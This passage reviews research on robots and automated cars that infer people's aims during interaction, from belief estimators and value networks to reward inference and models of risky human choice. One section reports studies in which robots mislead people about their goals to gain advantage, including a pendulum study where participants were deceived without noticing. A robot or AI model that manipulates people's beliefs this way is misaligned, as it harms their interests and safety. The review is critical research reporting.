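Chen and colleagues always gave the two cars the same true type and the same estimator. The shared belief started with an 80 percent chance that each car was aggressive, or an 80 percent chance that each was cautious, so it was either right about both cars or wrong about both.

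When the belief was wrong, pairs of empathetic cars had fewer collisions and a higher combined reward than non-empathetic pairs. The formal hypothesis required only that this hold for some set of starting positions. The non-empathetic cars never chose the right policy. The empathetic cars tended to find it when they were behind the other car. Chen and colleagues suggest that the leading car's actions reveal more, because a car that barely accelerates away from a close encounter evidently tolerates being close.

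When the shared belief was right, allowing for error made no significant difference. The two estimators then mostly agree, because the type that a non-empathetic car assumes the other knows is also the most likely type under the shared belief. Both kinds of car also did better than with a wrong belief. A designer who can make a car's aims obvious before it reaches the intersection may therefore not need the estimator that needs more computation.

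These simulations don't cover an empathetic robot that meets a person who assumes their own aims are obvious. They also don't cover an aggressive car meeting a cautious one, as in Ren and colleagues' example.

### Wrong beliefs or wrong values?

The cars in these simulations get their equilibrium values from neural networks, because computing them exactly would take too long during a drive. A collision can therefore come from a wrong belief or from an inaccurate network. Two later papers from the group give collision rates that help separate these causes. *Approximating Discontinuous Nash Equilibrial Values of Two-Player General-Sum Differential Games* (Zhang, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022) reports rates for empathetic cars. *Value Approximation for Two-Player General-Sum Differential Games with State Constraints* (Zhang, Ghimire and colleagues, 2023) repeats those figures and adds rates for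 non-empathetic cars.

Both papers compare two ways of training the networks. "Supervised" networks learn from 1,700 exactly solved encounters. "Hybrid" networks learn from 1,000 and are also trained to satisfy the game's governing equation at 60,000 other states. The rates count only collisions that exact equilibrium play would have avoided. In the table, "belief wrong" means that each car starts out 80 percent sure that the other is cautious when it is aggressive, or the reverse.

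| Network | Both cars are | Aims known | Belief right, either estimator | Belief wrong, empathetic | Belief wrong, non-empathetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | Aggressive | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.00% | 2.67% |
| Hybrid | Cautious | 1.33% | 0.67% | 2.00% | 2.67% |
| Supervised | Aggressive | 1.67% | 0.00% | 8.00% | 4.00% |
| Supervised | Cautious | 4.33% | 6.67% | 2.67% | 2.67% |

When both cars know each other's aims, neither has a wrong belief, so every collision in that column comes from the network. The clearest sign in the data that wrong beliefs cause collisions comes from aggressive cars with hybrid networks. Their collision rate is zero when they know each other's aims or hold the right belief about them, and it rises to 2 percent or more when the belief is wrong.

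Even here the separation is incomplete, because a wrong belief also changes which network a car uses. An aggressive car that believes the other is cautious uses the network for mixed pairs, which had the highest collision rate of the hybrid networks, 3.50 percent, even when aims were known. Only a test that combined wrong beliefs with exact values could show how much of the 2 percent is due to belief alone.

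This pattern does not hold with the supervised networks. Cautious cars collided less often when they wrongly believed each other to be aggressive (2.67 percent against 6.67 percent). Aggressive cars with a wrong belief collided twice as often when they used the empathetic estimator as when they used the other one. Even when an estimator correctly identifies the other car's aims, the cars can collide if the network for those aims is poor.

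The advantage of empathy with hybrid networks is also very small. The gap between 2.00 and 2.67 percent would be four collisions across the 600 starting states the papers describe. But every rate in the last three columns is a multiple of 1 in 150, so the gap may be a single collision. These figures therefore only weakly support Chen and colleagues' result.

Errors in the network can matter far more than errors in belief. When Zhang and colleagues trained a network on the governing equation alone, aggressive cars that knew each other's aims still collided in 84.8 percent of tests. The value function jumps at the edge of the collision zone, and randomly sampled states almost never land on the jump. For example, a simple step function has zero slope everywhere except at the step, so a flat line satisfies the equation at nearly every point the training checks.

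Another network in the 2023 paper identified the unsafe states well, but cars that used it for control collided in 42.3 percent of the same tests. This is probably because a car chooses its acceleration from the slope of the value function, and a network can get the boundary of the unsafe states right but the slope wrong. Checking that a network identifies unsafe states correctly is therefore not enough to show that a controller built on it is safe.

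### Robots that gain from a mistaken belief

In the cases so far, a driver's mistaken belief about the car harmed both sides, but a robot can also benefit from one. In another of Ren and colleagues' simulations, a cautious automated car took account of how the other driver would react to its next move. It advanced as an aggressive car would, though nobody had programmed it to bluff, and the other driver, who was also cautious, took it for aggressive and yielded. When the other driver was aggressive enough to accept a collision, the car followed the same strategy into the crossing area and then had to back out.

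Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, study this kind of behaviour as a game. The robot knows both sides' rewards, but the person is unsure of the robot's. They give the robot four possible models of the person:

- The person knows the robot's aims, so both play the ordinary Nash equilibrium.
- The robot can make the person believe whatever it likes.
- The person is fully rational and realises that the robot may be trying to influence them.
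- The person is "trusting". They learn the robot's aims from its actions, but assume that it acts as if they already knew them.

The trusting person and the non-empathetic car each assume that the uncertainty between them does not affect the other's actions.

In Losey and Sadigh's example, a robot and a person set a table in two rounds. Each can carry up to two plates per round, but they can't carry at the same time. Each gets 1 point for every plate on the table at the end, whoever brought it. Carrying $u$ plates subtracts $0.2u^2$ points from the robot's score or $0.25u^2$ from the person's.

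If the person knows this, the robot brings two plates in each round and the person brings none. The robot scores $4-0.2\times(4+4)=2.4$ and the person scores 4. With a trusting person, the robot brings only one plate in the first round. A robot acting openly would do this only if its cost factor were above 1/3, because the second plate adds 1 point but takes away three times the cost factor for effort. The person concludes that carrying is hard for the robot and brings two plates in the second round. The robot now scores $3-0.2=2.8$ and the person scores $3-0.25\times4=2$. By misleading the person, the robot gains 0.4 points while the person loses 2, and together they bring one plate fewer.

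A fully rational person who started out confident that the robot's cost was low would not be fooled by this, and the robot would carry all four plates. But a fully rational person who started out thinking every cost factor from 0 to 1.5 was equally likely would still end up carrying two plates.

Losey and Sadigh also simulated two partners pushing a table to a goal. The robot began by pulling the table the wrong way, which convinced the simulated person that the robot put little weight on reaching the goal and that they should take over. This lowered the total cost for both partners. If the person didn't learn from the robot's actions, the pull was wasted, and the robot could do worse than by playing the equilibrium.

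Ten volunteers then used a keyboard to balance a simulated pendulum on a cart with help from a robot. In five trials the robot always pushed to keep the pendulum upright. In the other five, it pushed the wrong way at the start. Its designers also wanted it to get people more involved, as a rehabilitation robot might. With the misleading robot, people used the controls for significantly more of the time, but the pendulum stayed upright for significantly less.

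On a seven-point scale, participants' agreement that the robot's goal was to keep the pendulum upright fell from 5.60 to 3.45, but their ratings of how well they understood its objective barely changed (5.45 and 5.05). They were misled without noticing that they understood the robot less. Losey and Sadigh wrote the two pushing rules by hand, so the study shows that people respond to such a signal but does not test the full game solution.

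This matters for safety because the robot makes the situation worse to change what the person believes. With a pendulum on a screen, the worst result is a failed trial, but a car that drifted towards another lane to make its driver pay attention would depend on the driver reacting in time. A safety argument also can't assume that mistaken beliefs will fade as people gain experience, because the robot may do better by maintaining them.

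*Intent Demonstration in General-Sum Dynamic Games via Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations* (Li, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for games in which one player knows everyone's aims and the others estimate that player's aims. Even if the others start with the correct estimate, the informed player can often do strictly better than at the equilibrium by shifting the others' estimates.

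The designer can counter this by penalising the informed player for the others' errors:

$$\rho_1\times\text{task cost}\;+\;\rho_2\times(\text{estimate}-\text{true aim})^2$$

With $\rho_2$ at zero, the informed player corrects a mistake only when doing so helps with the task. In a simulation of two partners moving furniture, the informed one wanted to turn it from 35 degrees to 17. The other's estimate of the target improved more slowly than if the informed partner had ignored that estimate when planning, because correcting it wasn't worth the effort. When the target was 63 degrees, further from the start, the informed partner did correct the estimate. With $\rho_2$ above zero, a robot arm lifting a pot with another arm exaggerated its reach towards its own handle, so that the other arm could tell sooner which handle to take.

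### Both cars as learners

In Li and colleagues' game, one side has nothing to learn. Soltanian and Zhang (2025) drop that assumption in *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games for Mutual Learning*. In their method, N-PACE, both sides start out uncertain, and each keeps track of what the other has learned so far. N-PACE extends the idea of the empathetic estimator to aims that can take any value in a range.

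Suppose car 1 estimates car 2's aims as $\hat\theta_2$. The usual method predicts car 2's action $\pi_2$, compares it with the actual action $u_2$, and adjusts the estimate to reduce the difference:

$$\hat\theta_2\ \leftarrow\ \hat\theta_2-\alpha\,\big(\pi_2(x;\hat\theta_2,\theta_1)-u_2\big)\,\frac{\partial \pi_2}{\partial\hat\theta_2}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning. The prediction uses $\theta_1$, car 1's true aims, which car 2 doesn't know. N-PACE replaces it with $\hat\theta_1$, car 2's current estimate of those aims. Car 1 can't observe this estimate, but can compute it by applying car 2's learning rule to its own past actions. (In the simulations, Soltanian and Zhang use a Bayesian version of the rule.)

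They tested it on 300 simulated encounters at an intersection, each lasting 5 seconds, with the aggressiveness of both cars drawn at random.

| What the cars assume | Collisions in 300 runs |
|---|---|
| Both know each other's aims | 0 |
| Each assumes the other knows its aims | 12 |
| N-PACE | 4 |
| N-PACE with weak signalling | 1 |
| N-PACE with medium or strong signalling | 0 |

Four collisions remained with N-PACE alone, which Soltanian and Zhang attribute to the time it takes to learn. To speed up learning, they add a signalling term to each car's cost. For car 1 the term is $\eta(\hat\theta_1-\theta_1)^2$, which penalises the car when the other misjudges its aims. Each car then chooses actions that make its aims clearer, looking only one step ahead to keep the computation manageable. The three signalling conditions used weights $\eta$ of 0.1, 1 and 10. The term rewards a car for correcting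 the other's belief, whereas Losey and Sadigh's robot had an incentive to distort it.

In a lane-merging simulation, each car at first took the other for a very careful driver, although one was highly aggressive and the other moderately careful. When each assumed the other knew its aims, they collided. With N-PACE, the more careful car recognised the other's aggressiveness and yielded, slightly later than if it had known from the start. The same error can also make cooperation fail. In a third simulation, a pilot knew only the horizontal position of a landing site and an autopilot knew only the vertical one. They landed close to the target with N-PACE, but elsewhere when each treated the other as fully informed.

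N-PACE requires each car to know the other's learning rule and first guess. Two cars from one manufacturer could share these, but a person's are unknown. If the car starts from the wrong first guess for a person, it tracks a belief that the person doesn't hold. Its predictions are biased much like those of a car that assumes the person already knows its aims. Soltanian and Zhang leave inferring a person's learning rule to future work.

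### Mistaken people who still play perfectly

Most of the simulated people and cars that are wrong about the other side's aims still play the equilibrium action for the aims they think it has. These include Chen and colleagues' cars, the uncertain players in Li and colleagues' games and the N-PACE cars without signalling. Ren and colleagues' cars instead choose the best move against what they predict the other will do, which need not be an equilibrium move. One type of partner in Losey and Sadigh's table-pushing simulation expects the robot to repeat its last action. Players that set out to shape the other's beliefs also depart from the equilibrium. Even so, each of them does what it calculates to be best. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the rationality parameter affects only how the cars interpret each other, and they always take the highest-value action themselves. The only real people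 were the ten volunteers with the pendulum.

This makes the inference easier than it would be on a road, because every action carries information about aims and beliefs. A real driver may pause to look for a street sign, but in Ren and colleagues' table, a driver stays still only if they are cautious, whatever they think of the automated car. Suppose a paused driver is in fact aggressive. With the same noise as in the earlier example, the driver stays still with probability 0.9 when the table predicts 0, 0.09 when it predicts 1, and 0.01 when it predicts 5. After two pauses, the empathetic car's estimated probability that the driver is aggressive falls from 20 percent to 0.05 percent, and the non-empathetic car's falls even further. Both cars would then expect the driver to keep waiting, even though the driver could pull out at any moment.

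## A robot that must infer what the person wants

A robot working next to a stranger must infer what the person is trying to do from their movements alone, whereas two cars that run the same learning rule can keep track of each other's mistakes. Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play*, built such a robot for tasks in which the robot and the person have separate jobs but share a space.

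### Which equilibrium is the person playing?

Two simulated robot arms reach over the same table. The robot controls one arm and the person controls the other. Each arm has to pick up its own object and carry it to its own destination. Each side's cost is the time it takes to finish, or infinity if the arms collide. As at the single-lane bridge, the game often has several equilibria, which differ in who goes first.

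The robot samples seven paths for each arm and adds the option of staying still, which gives 64 pairs of plans. It simulates every pair, keeps the Nash equilibria, and drops any that are worse for both sides than another. It then picks the equilibrium $a$ with the highest score:

$$p(a)=p_{\text{norm}}(a)\;p_{\text{person}}(a),\qquad p_{\text{norm}}(a)\propto e^{-50\min(c_R(a),\,c_H(a))}$$

Here $c_R$ and $c_H$ are the robot's and the person's costs. The first factor represents a social norm that whoever has the shortest clear path goes first. The second factor starts out equal for all equilibria. As the person moves, the robot compares their motion with the equilibria it computed at the start, and estimates whether this person tends towards equilibria that favour themselves or ones that favour the robot. It doesn't estimate the person's reward, because it assumes that everyone wants to finish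 quickly without a collision.

Bansal and colleagues compared this robot with three simpler ones. They counted safety stops, in which the simulator halted the arms just before a collision, and added no time for a stop. Each robot did 30 trials with a simulated partner that behaved defensively, selfishly or according to the norm. Six people then used a gamepad to work with three of the robots, for six trials each.

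| Robot | How it chooses | Time, simulated partner | Stops, simulated partner | Time, people | Stops, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive | Assumes the partner wants to delay it | Slowest | Fewest | Slowest | Few |
| Selfish | Takes the equilibrium that suits it best | Fast | Most | Fast | Few |
| Norm-following | Uses the norm alone | Fast | Fewer than selfish | Not tested | Not tested |
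| Inferring | Uses the norm and the partner's behaviour | Fast | Second fewest | Fast | Most |

In trials with people, the defensive robot took 36 percent longer than the selfish one. The inferring robot had the most safety stops, although Bansal and colleagues had predicted that it would have fewer than the selfish robot. They suggest that people learned to handle the two simple robots, whose stops became rarer over the trials. If a robot always goes first, a person soon learns to wait. The inferring robot kept adapting to people's behaviour, which may have made it harder for them to learn what it would do. The robot's arm could also act faster than a person with a gamepad, so letting it go first was often easiest.

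Six people are too few for significance tests, and Bansal and colleagues ran none. Still, the results with simulated partners did not predict the results with people well. The simulated partners chose their moves by the same three rules as the simpler robots and did not learn from one trial to the next.

### Working backwards from motion to reward

Most robots of this kind have to infer the reward as well. In an inverse game, the robot looks for the reward under which the observed motion would be an equilibrium. If $y_t$ is the position the robot measures at time $t$, and $x_t(\theta)$ is the position at the equilibrium for a person with reward parameters $\theta$, the estimate is

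$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\ \sum_t \lVert y_t-x_t(\theta)\rVert^2$$

The computer starts from a guess, solves the game, calculates how the equilibrium path would shift if the guess changed slightly, and adjusts the guess to bring the path closer to the measurements. It repeats this until the guess stops changing.

The formula has only $\theta$ to adjust, so anything unusual about how the person moves ends up in the estimated reward. Suppose a pedestrian is 2 metres from the kerb as a robot car approaches. In the robot's model, walking at speed $v$ costs the pedestrian

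$$(v-1.5)^2+c\,s\,v^2$$

The first term penalises any departure from a normal pace of 1.5 metres per second, and the second represents the danger of walking out. The number $s$ is 1 if the car keeps its speed and 2 if it accelerates. The robot must infer $c$, which is how much the pedestrian minds the danger. The pedestrian's best speed is $1.5/(1+cs)$.

The true value of $c$ is 0.25, so an alert, healthy pedestrian would walk at 1.2 metres per second. But the robot has measured an average speed of 0.5 metres per second, from which it infers that $c$ is 2. The pedestrian might have a bad knee and be unable to walk faster, or might be looking at a phone. They might also keep hesitating, having walked at 1.2 metres per second in five of the last twelve measurements and stood still in the other seven. In all three cases, the robot infers that the pedestrian minds the danger eight times as much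 as they actually do.

The robot then considers accelerating. With $c$ at 2, it predicts that the pedestrian will slow to 0.3 metres per second and cover 0.9 metres in the next 3 seconds, well short of the kerb. If the phone user looks up and walks at the 1.0 metres per second that their true $c$ implies, they will be a metre into the road by then. The person with the bad knee won't slow down at all. Here the game gives a worse prediction than extending the average speed would, because the robot has wrongly inferred that the person is timid and so predicts that they will give way when it accelerates.

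### How far a wrong human model can mislead

*Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person who looks at most four steps ahead on a grid. The person walks to a reward at the bottom because the reward at the top is too far away to notice. A robot that assumes the person is noisily rational concludes that the bottom reward can't be worth much less than the top one. In tests on random problems and a driving task, wrongly assuming noisy rationality did far more harm than the differences between one kind of irrationality and another.

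A robot that knows what kind of irrationality to expect can estimate how strong that irrationality is. In *Inferring Foresightedness in Dynamic Noncooperative Games*, Armstrong, Park and colleagues (2024) multiply each person's cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ and infer the discount factor $\gamma$ along with the person's goal. At a $\gamma$ of 0.5, a cost ten steps away has about a thousandth of its full weight. Their method reduced the error in the reconstructed paths by over 33 percent on average, compared with a method that fixed $\gamma$ at 1.

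That is less impressive than it sounds, because an extra adjustable number per person helps any model fit. One test used simulated delivery robots that were short-sighted by design, and the other used a single real encounter of about six and a half seconds between two cars and two pedestrians in Aachen. In the delivery test, changing the discount factors hardly changed the equilibrium as long as both robots' factors were similar and above about 0.5, so one could not tell from their motion alone how far ahead they were looking.

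How far a small error in the human model can distort the inferred reward depends on what one assumes about the error. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves a pessimistic result and an optimistic one. The pessimistic result is that even when the model is arbitrarily close to the person's true behaviour, the squared error in the inferred reward can exceed half its largest possible value. The proof assumes that the person's behaviour differs from the model only at the exact actions the robot observed, which is unlikely in practice.

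The optimistic result rules out such coincidences. It assumes log-concavity, which roughly means that as a reward parameter rises, an action that has started to become less likely never becomes more likely again. In that case,

$$\text{expected squared reward error}\ \le\ \frac{2}{k}\times\text{model error}$$

where $k$ measures how strongly the condition holds, and the model error is the average divergence between the person's true choice probabilities and the assumed ones. Improving the human model then lowers the ceiling on the reward error in proportion.

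The ceiling may be too high to be useful, however. For a short-sighted person, Hong and colleagues bound the model error by

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $\tilde\gamma$ and $\gamma^*$ are the assumed and true discount factors. With five actions, a largest reward of 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, this comes to 50. For comparison, two coins that land heads 99 percent and 1 percent of the time have a divergence of only about 4.5.

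The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad, and inferred the pad's position as the reward. People misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways to reach the pad. As Hong and colleagues made their model of the pilot more like the real players, the error in the inferred position shrank, with no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the position.

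Skalse and Abate (2024) argue against measuring reward errors by squared distance in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Doubling every reward produces a large distance even though the person's preferences stay the same. Two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together but imply opposite preferences. They instead compare how two rewards rank all possible ways of behaving. By that measure, no error in the discount factor is safe, however small.

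For example, suppose a robot assumes that a person's discount factor is 0.9, and considers a reward that subtracts 9,000 when the person enters a place and adds 10,000 when they leave it one step later. The 10,000 is worth $0.9\times10{,}000=9{,}000$ at the time of entry, so the two amounts cancel and the robot can't infer from the person's behaviour whether the reward includes them. If the person's true discount factor is 0.91, the two amounts are together worth 100 instead of nothing, which could outweigh everything else the person cares about.

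Skalse and Abate find the same fragility when the robot is slightly wrong about how actions change the world. An error in the rationality parameter, beta, doesn't cause this problem if the person is noisily rational, because halving beta and doubling every reward predicts the same choices. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this kind of analysis to many more models of human behaviour.

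These are worst cases over all conceivable rewards. Skalse and Abate point out that a designer may avoid them by allowing only certain rewards, as long as the true one is among them. Robot cars usually restrict the rewards this way, inferring only a few numbers such as a goal position or a preferred speed. But the example of the pedestrian with the phone shows that a robot can infer a badly wrong reward even when the reward is a single number.

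### Keeping every plausible answer

A single best estimate can also mislead even when the human model is right, because the person may not yet have done anything that reveals their goal. In *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, by Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026), a robot car approaches an intersection while an oncoming car may go straight or turn left across its path. Until the other car reaches the intersection, its motion fits both goals almost equally well. The formula for $\hat\theta$ still returns one goal, which depends largely on where the search started, and the planner treats that goal as certain.

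Jain and colleagues train two neural networks to produce a distribution over goals. The first network turns the last 15 observations into a probability distribution over 16 abstract numbers, and the second turns any draw from that distribution into a possible goal. During training, a game solver computes the equilibrium path for each goal, and the computer adjusts both networks until these paths match the recorded ones. Nobody has to label the recordings with the drivers' true goals. Training took about 14 hours on 560 simulated encounters, but the car can then draw 1,000 possible goals in 7 milliseconds because it no longer needs the game solver for this step.

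The table gives collision rates for runs in which the other car turned left. Jain and colleagues counted a run as a collision if the cars came closer together than they ever did in runs where the robot knew the other car's goal.

| What the robot plans with | Other car arrives first | Robot arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| The full distribution | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| The most probable goal in that distribution | 0.78% | 2.24% |
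| The best-fitting goal, random starting guess | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| The best-fitting goal, starting guess from past encounters | 16.28% | 6.03% |
| A goal drawn from past encounters, ignoring this car's motion | 17.83% | 7.59% |

Every rate in the first column is a multiple of 1 in 129, so 0.78 percent may be a single collision. Using the best-fitting goal worked little better than guessing without using the other car's motion. Most of the improvement came from combining the motion with knowledge of what drivers usually do there, since using even just the most probable goal from the distribution cut collisions from about 17 percent to under 1 percent. Keeping the whole distribution helped more when the robot arrived first. In those runs, the robot that relied on the most probable goal sometimes entered the intersection at the same time as the other car, and both had to brake.

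The distribution can also show that the robot lacks information. In a second test, one car followed another on a single-lane road, and the robot had to infer how fast the rear driver wanted to go. When the rear driver was stuck behind a slower car, the rear car's motion could not reveal the driver's preferred speed, so the distribution stayed broad.

But this uncertainty covers only the driver's goal. The simulated drivers all played the game the networks had trained on, knew the robot's goal, and never hesitated or looked at a phone. A distracted driver could lead the robot to infer the wrong goal with little uncertainty.

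### Planning for the moment of certainty

A robot with several hypotheses still has to act. If it assumes that it will never find out which is true, its plan has to work for all of them, and it may brake when it doesn't need to. Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues (2023), in *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction*, let it plan on finding out at a later time $t_b$, the branching time. The robot makes one plan for each possible intent $\theta$, and all the plans must start the same way:

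$$\min\ \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,J_R(\mathbf{u}_R^\theta,\mathbf{u}_H^\theta)\qquad\text{with } u_{R,t}^\theta \text{ the same for every } \theta \text{ while } t<t_b$$

Here $b(\theta)$ is the robot's current belief that the person has intent $\theta$, and $J_R$ is the robot's cost. For each intent, the modelled person best-responds to the robot's plan for that intent. If a pedestrian in the road might walk on or turn back, the car can slow a little now and decide later which side to pass on.

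Peters and colleagues simulated this encounter and a motorway overtaking manoeuvre from 70 starting positions each. Planners that relied on a single prediction failed significantly more often than the others, which each failed in under 1 percent of runs. Contingency planning was also more efficient than assuming that the uncertainty would never end, but only when the robot kept updating its estimate of $t_b$. A robot that always expected to be certain at the next step was just as safe in these tests but less efficient.

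A robot that infers a person's intent later than planned can still be dangerous. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and needs 10 metres to stop, or 8 metres to swerve to either side of a pedestrian. If its planner predicts that the pedestrian's intent will be clear by the time the car is 8 metres away, the car can keep its speed until then. The planner in these simulations updates every 0.2 seconds, in which time the car travels 2 metres, so its last chance to stop comes just one update before it has to pick a side. If it doesn't brake then and the pedestrian is still hesitating at the next update, no action is safe for both intents.

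The robot estimates $t_b$ by simulating how a perfectly rational person with each intent would move and counting the steps until its belief would settle. A hesitant person reveals less about their intent with each step, so the estimate will tend to be too early for the people who most need extra time.

Jain and colleagues' car, which plans in a similar way, had this problem in one simulated encounter. By the time it inferred that the other car was turning left, it had already committed to passing on the right. Its planner could find no workable path, so it made an emergency stop. A version with a camera did better because the other car's colour indicated its intent, as a turn signal might. When the other car turned left and arrived first, the camera reduced the collision rate from 1.57 percent to zero.

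### When the goal itself changes

These planners assume that the person has one goal throughout and acts sensibly on it. Suppose a driver signals for a motorway exit but stays in the lane. The robot may have inferred the wrong goal, for example because the signal was left on from an earlier lane change. The driver may still want the exit but have missed it, which means they acted against their own interests. Or the driver may have changed their mind. The motion so far is the same in all three cases, but a driver who missed the exit is most likely to swerve back towards it.

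A robot that assumes a person's goal is fixed is slow to detect a change. Suppose each observation is twice as likely under goal A as under goal B. After 20 observations, the odds are about a million to one in favour of A. If the person then switches to B and each new observation favours B by the same factor, the robot needs another 20 observations to return to even odds. At 0.2 seconds per observation, that takes 4 seconds. A robot that allows a 1 percent chance of a switch at every step never gives A a probability above about 99 percent, so it favours B within six observations of the switch.

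*I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot that helps someone cook one of 30 recipes without being told which, when the person may switch recipes partway through. Some earlier actions can still be useful after a switch, since the new recipe may need the same chopped fruit as the old one. The robot therefore tracks up to three subsets of the person's past actions that might still be relevant. If none of them fits any recipe it knows, it infers that the person has switched and looks for new subsets that fit, dropping actions specific to a few recipes before those common to many. The robot also does the steps that many recipes share, which leaves the person with steps that reveal more about what they are making.

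Ghose and colleagues tested all 870 ordered pairs of different recipes with simulated cooks. When the cooks switched recipes, the robot settled on the right one sooner than a method that allowed for changes but considered only recent actions, and sooner than two methods that assumed a fixed goal. This was also true when the cooks made mistakes at 10 percent of their steps. A complete run took about 29 steps, shared between the cook and the robot, so roughly three in four of these cooks would have made at least one mistake.

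The only test with a physical robot was a single demonstration in which one of the researchers played the cook. The researcher switched from making a berry smoothie to making a fruit parfait, and the robot detected the change when the researcher put the yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. The other method that allowed for changes of goal didn't detect the switch until the last step.

This robot takes 2 to 5 seconds to choose each action and assumes that the two sides take turns and never wait. It would be too slow for the pedestrian at the kerb, and it cannot represent someone who stands still while deciding.

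## Drivers and co-workers who misjudge risk

A driver approaching a yellow light can't be sure whether it will turn red before they get there. A robot car waiting to turn left across their path may have an accurate model of what the driver wants and still predict the wrong action, because the driver misjudges the chance of a red light. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) argue in *When Humans Aren't Optimal* that noisy rationality is the wrong model for such choices, because people err in a consistent direction. If most drivers brake when carrying on would serve them better, a noisily rational model can give braking at most a 50% chance, as at the narrow crossing.

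### Distorted rewards and distorted chances

Kwon and colleagues turn instead to cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992 to describe how people choose between gambles. The theory changes both of the numbers that make up an expected reward. It replaces each reward $r$ with the value that the person feels:

$$v(r)=\begin{cases} r^{a} & \text{if } r\ge 0\\ -\lambda(-r)^{b} & \text{if } r<0\end{cases}$$

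When the exponents $a$ and $b$ are below 1, each extra dollar matters less than the one before. When $\lambda$ is above 1, the person is loss-averse, meaning that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. The theory also replaces each probability $p$ with a weight:

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

Losses use $\delta$ in place of $\gamma$. When these parameters are below 1, people give too much weight to rare outcomes and too little to common ones. If an action has several possible gains, the formula applies to the chance of doing at least as well as each gain, and a gain's weight is the formula's value for that gain minus its value for the next larger one. Losses work the same way, starting from the worst and using the chance of doing at least as badly. The theory is called cumulative because it adds up probabilities in this way.

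Kwon and colleagues scale the weights to add up to 1, multiply each by the felt value of its outcome, and sum the results. They use this sum instead of the expected reward in the usual exponential formula, so their risk-aware person is noisy as well as biased.

### Two yellow lights

In their driving scenario, a driver returning a rental car gets a $500 ticket for running a red light or a late fee for stopping. The late fees in the table are invented. The table also uses a rationality parameter (beta) of 0.1 and the typical values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated: 0.88 for both exponents, 2.25 for $\lambda$, 0.61 for $\gamma$ and 0.69 for $\delta$.

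| Chance of red | Late fee if the driver stops | Expected ticket if the driver goes | Noisily rational driver | Weight the risk-aware driver gives to red | Risk-aware driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $40 | $25 | Goes, 82% | 12% | Stops, 69% |
| 95% | $450 | $475 | Stops, 92% | 87% | Goes, 92% |

The robot car that assumes drivers are noisily rational wastes a few seconds at the first light waiting for a driver who stops, and at the second light it turns left in front of a driver who keeps going.

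The two models disagree about which action is more likely only when the choice is close. With a 5 percent chance of red, they disagree only if the late fee is between $25 and $46, and with a 95 percent chance, only if it is between $425 and $475. A driver who chooses wrongly within these ranges loses little on average, but the robot car can still have a serious crash.

Loss aversion doesn't change which action the driver prefers here. Every outcome is a loss or zero, so $\lambda$ multiplies the values of both actions and only makes the driver look more consistent, exactly as a higher beta would. Data from choices like these therefore can't separate the two parameters.

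### What people said they would do

Kwon and colleagues presented the scenario to 30 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They varied the chance of a red light (5 or 95 percent), the time allowed (8 seconds or no limit), and the information provided. Some questions gave only a vague warning that the light might turn red, some gave the exact chance, and some gave other drivers' experience, such as 19 red lights among 380 cars.

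Most people chose to stop in every condition, although going was the better choice when the light rarely turned red. Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to the answers and measured the error in each model's predictions on a logarithmic scale, where lower is better. The risk-aware model averaged −5.7 and the noisily rational one −3.3. All of the advantage came from the condition with a 5 percent chance of a red light. At 95 percent, where people chose well, the two models were about equally accurate. In separate questions where one action was much better than the other, people picked the better one 93 percent of the time.

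The study supports the claim that noise alone can't explain these answers, but the answers came from a questionnaire. Respondents had eight seconds to consider a yellow light, which is longer than drivers usually have, and they didn't have to brake.

### Stacking cups with a robot arm

In the second task, a person and a real robot arm stacked five cups into a tower, and the robot had to predict which cup the person would take. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable one was quicker to build and earned 105 points if it stood, but it fell 80 percent of the time and then earned nothing, so its expected score was 21.

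In an online survey of 50 people, 84 percent preferred the stable tower, according to the Stanford AI Lab's summary of the work. The noisily rational model scored −1.3 on the logarithmic scale, and the risk-aware model scored −8.7. A coin toss would score about −1.3 against an 84 percent majority.

Ten people from Stanford then built towers with the robot. Each did ten practice trials, five with each model, and then one recorded trial with each. The noisily rational robot predicted that the person would build the unstable tower and reached for the nearer cup. Because people built the stable tower in 75 percent of trials, the person and the robot often reached for the same cup, and the robot had to replan. The risk-aware robot predicted that the person would build the stable tower and reached for a cup that would help build it.

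People finished sooner with the risk-aware robot and rated the work as significantly more efficient. They also tended to prefer it, but that difference was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in how enjoyable they found the robot or how well they felt it understood them.

The evidence on safety is indirect. Kwon and colleagues measured how far the robot's hand travelled, reasoning that a longer path meant more interference, and did not report collisions. They describe the reduction in path length as significant at the 5 percent level, with a $t$ statistic of 2.24 for ten people, but a two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.052, just above that level.

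### Six parameters against one

The noisily rational model has one adjustable parameter and the risk-aware model has six. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the risk-aware model could overfit, and point out that they gave both models the same amount of data, but the extra parameters still give it an advantage. In the cup survey, the models have to fit only a single percentage, which six parameters can match almost exactly. A robot that counted how often people had built each tower would also have predicted the stable one.

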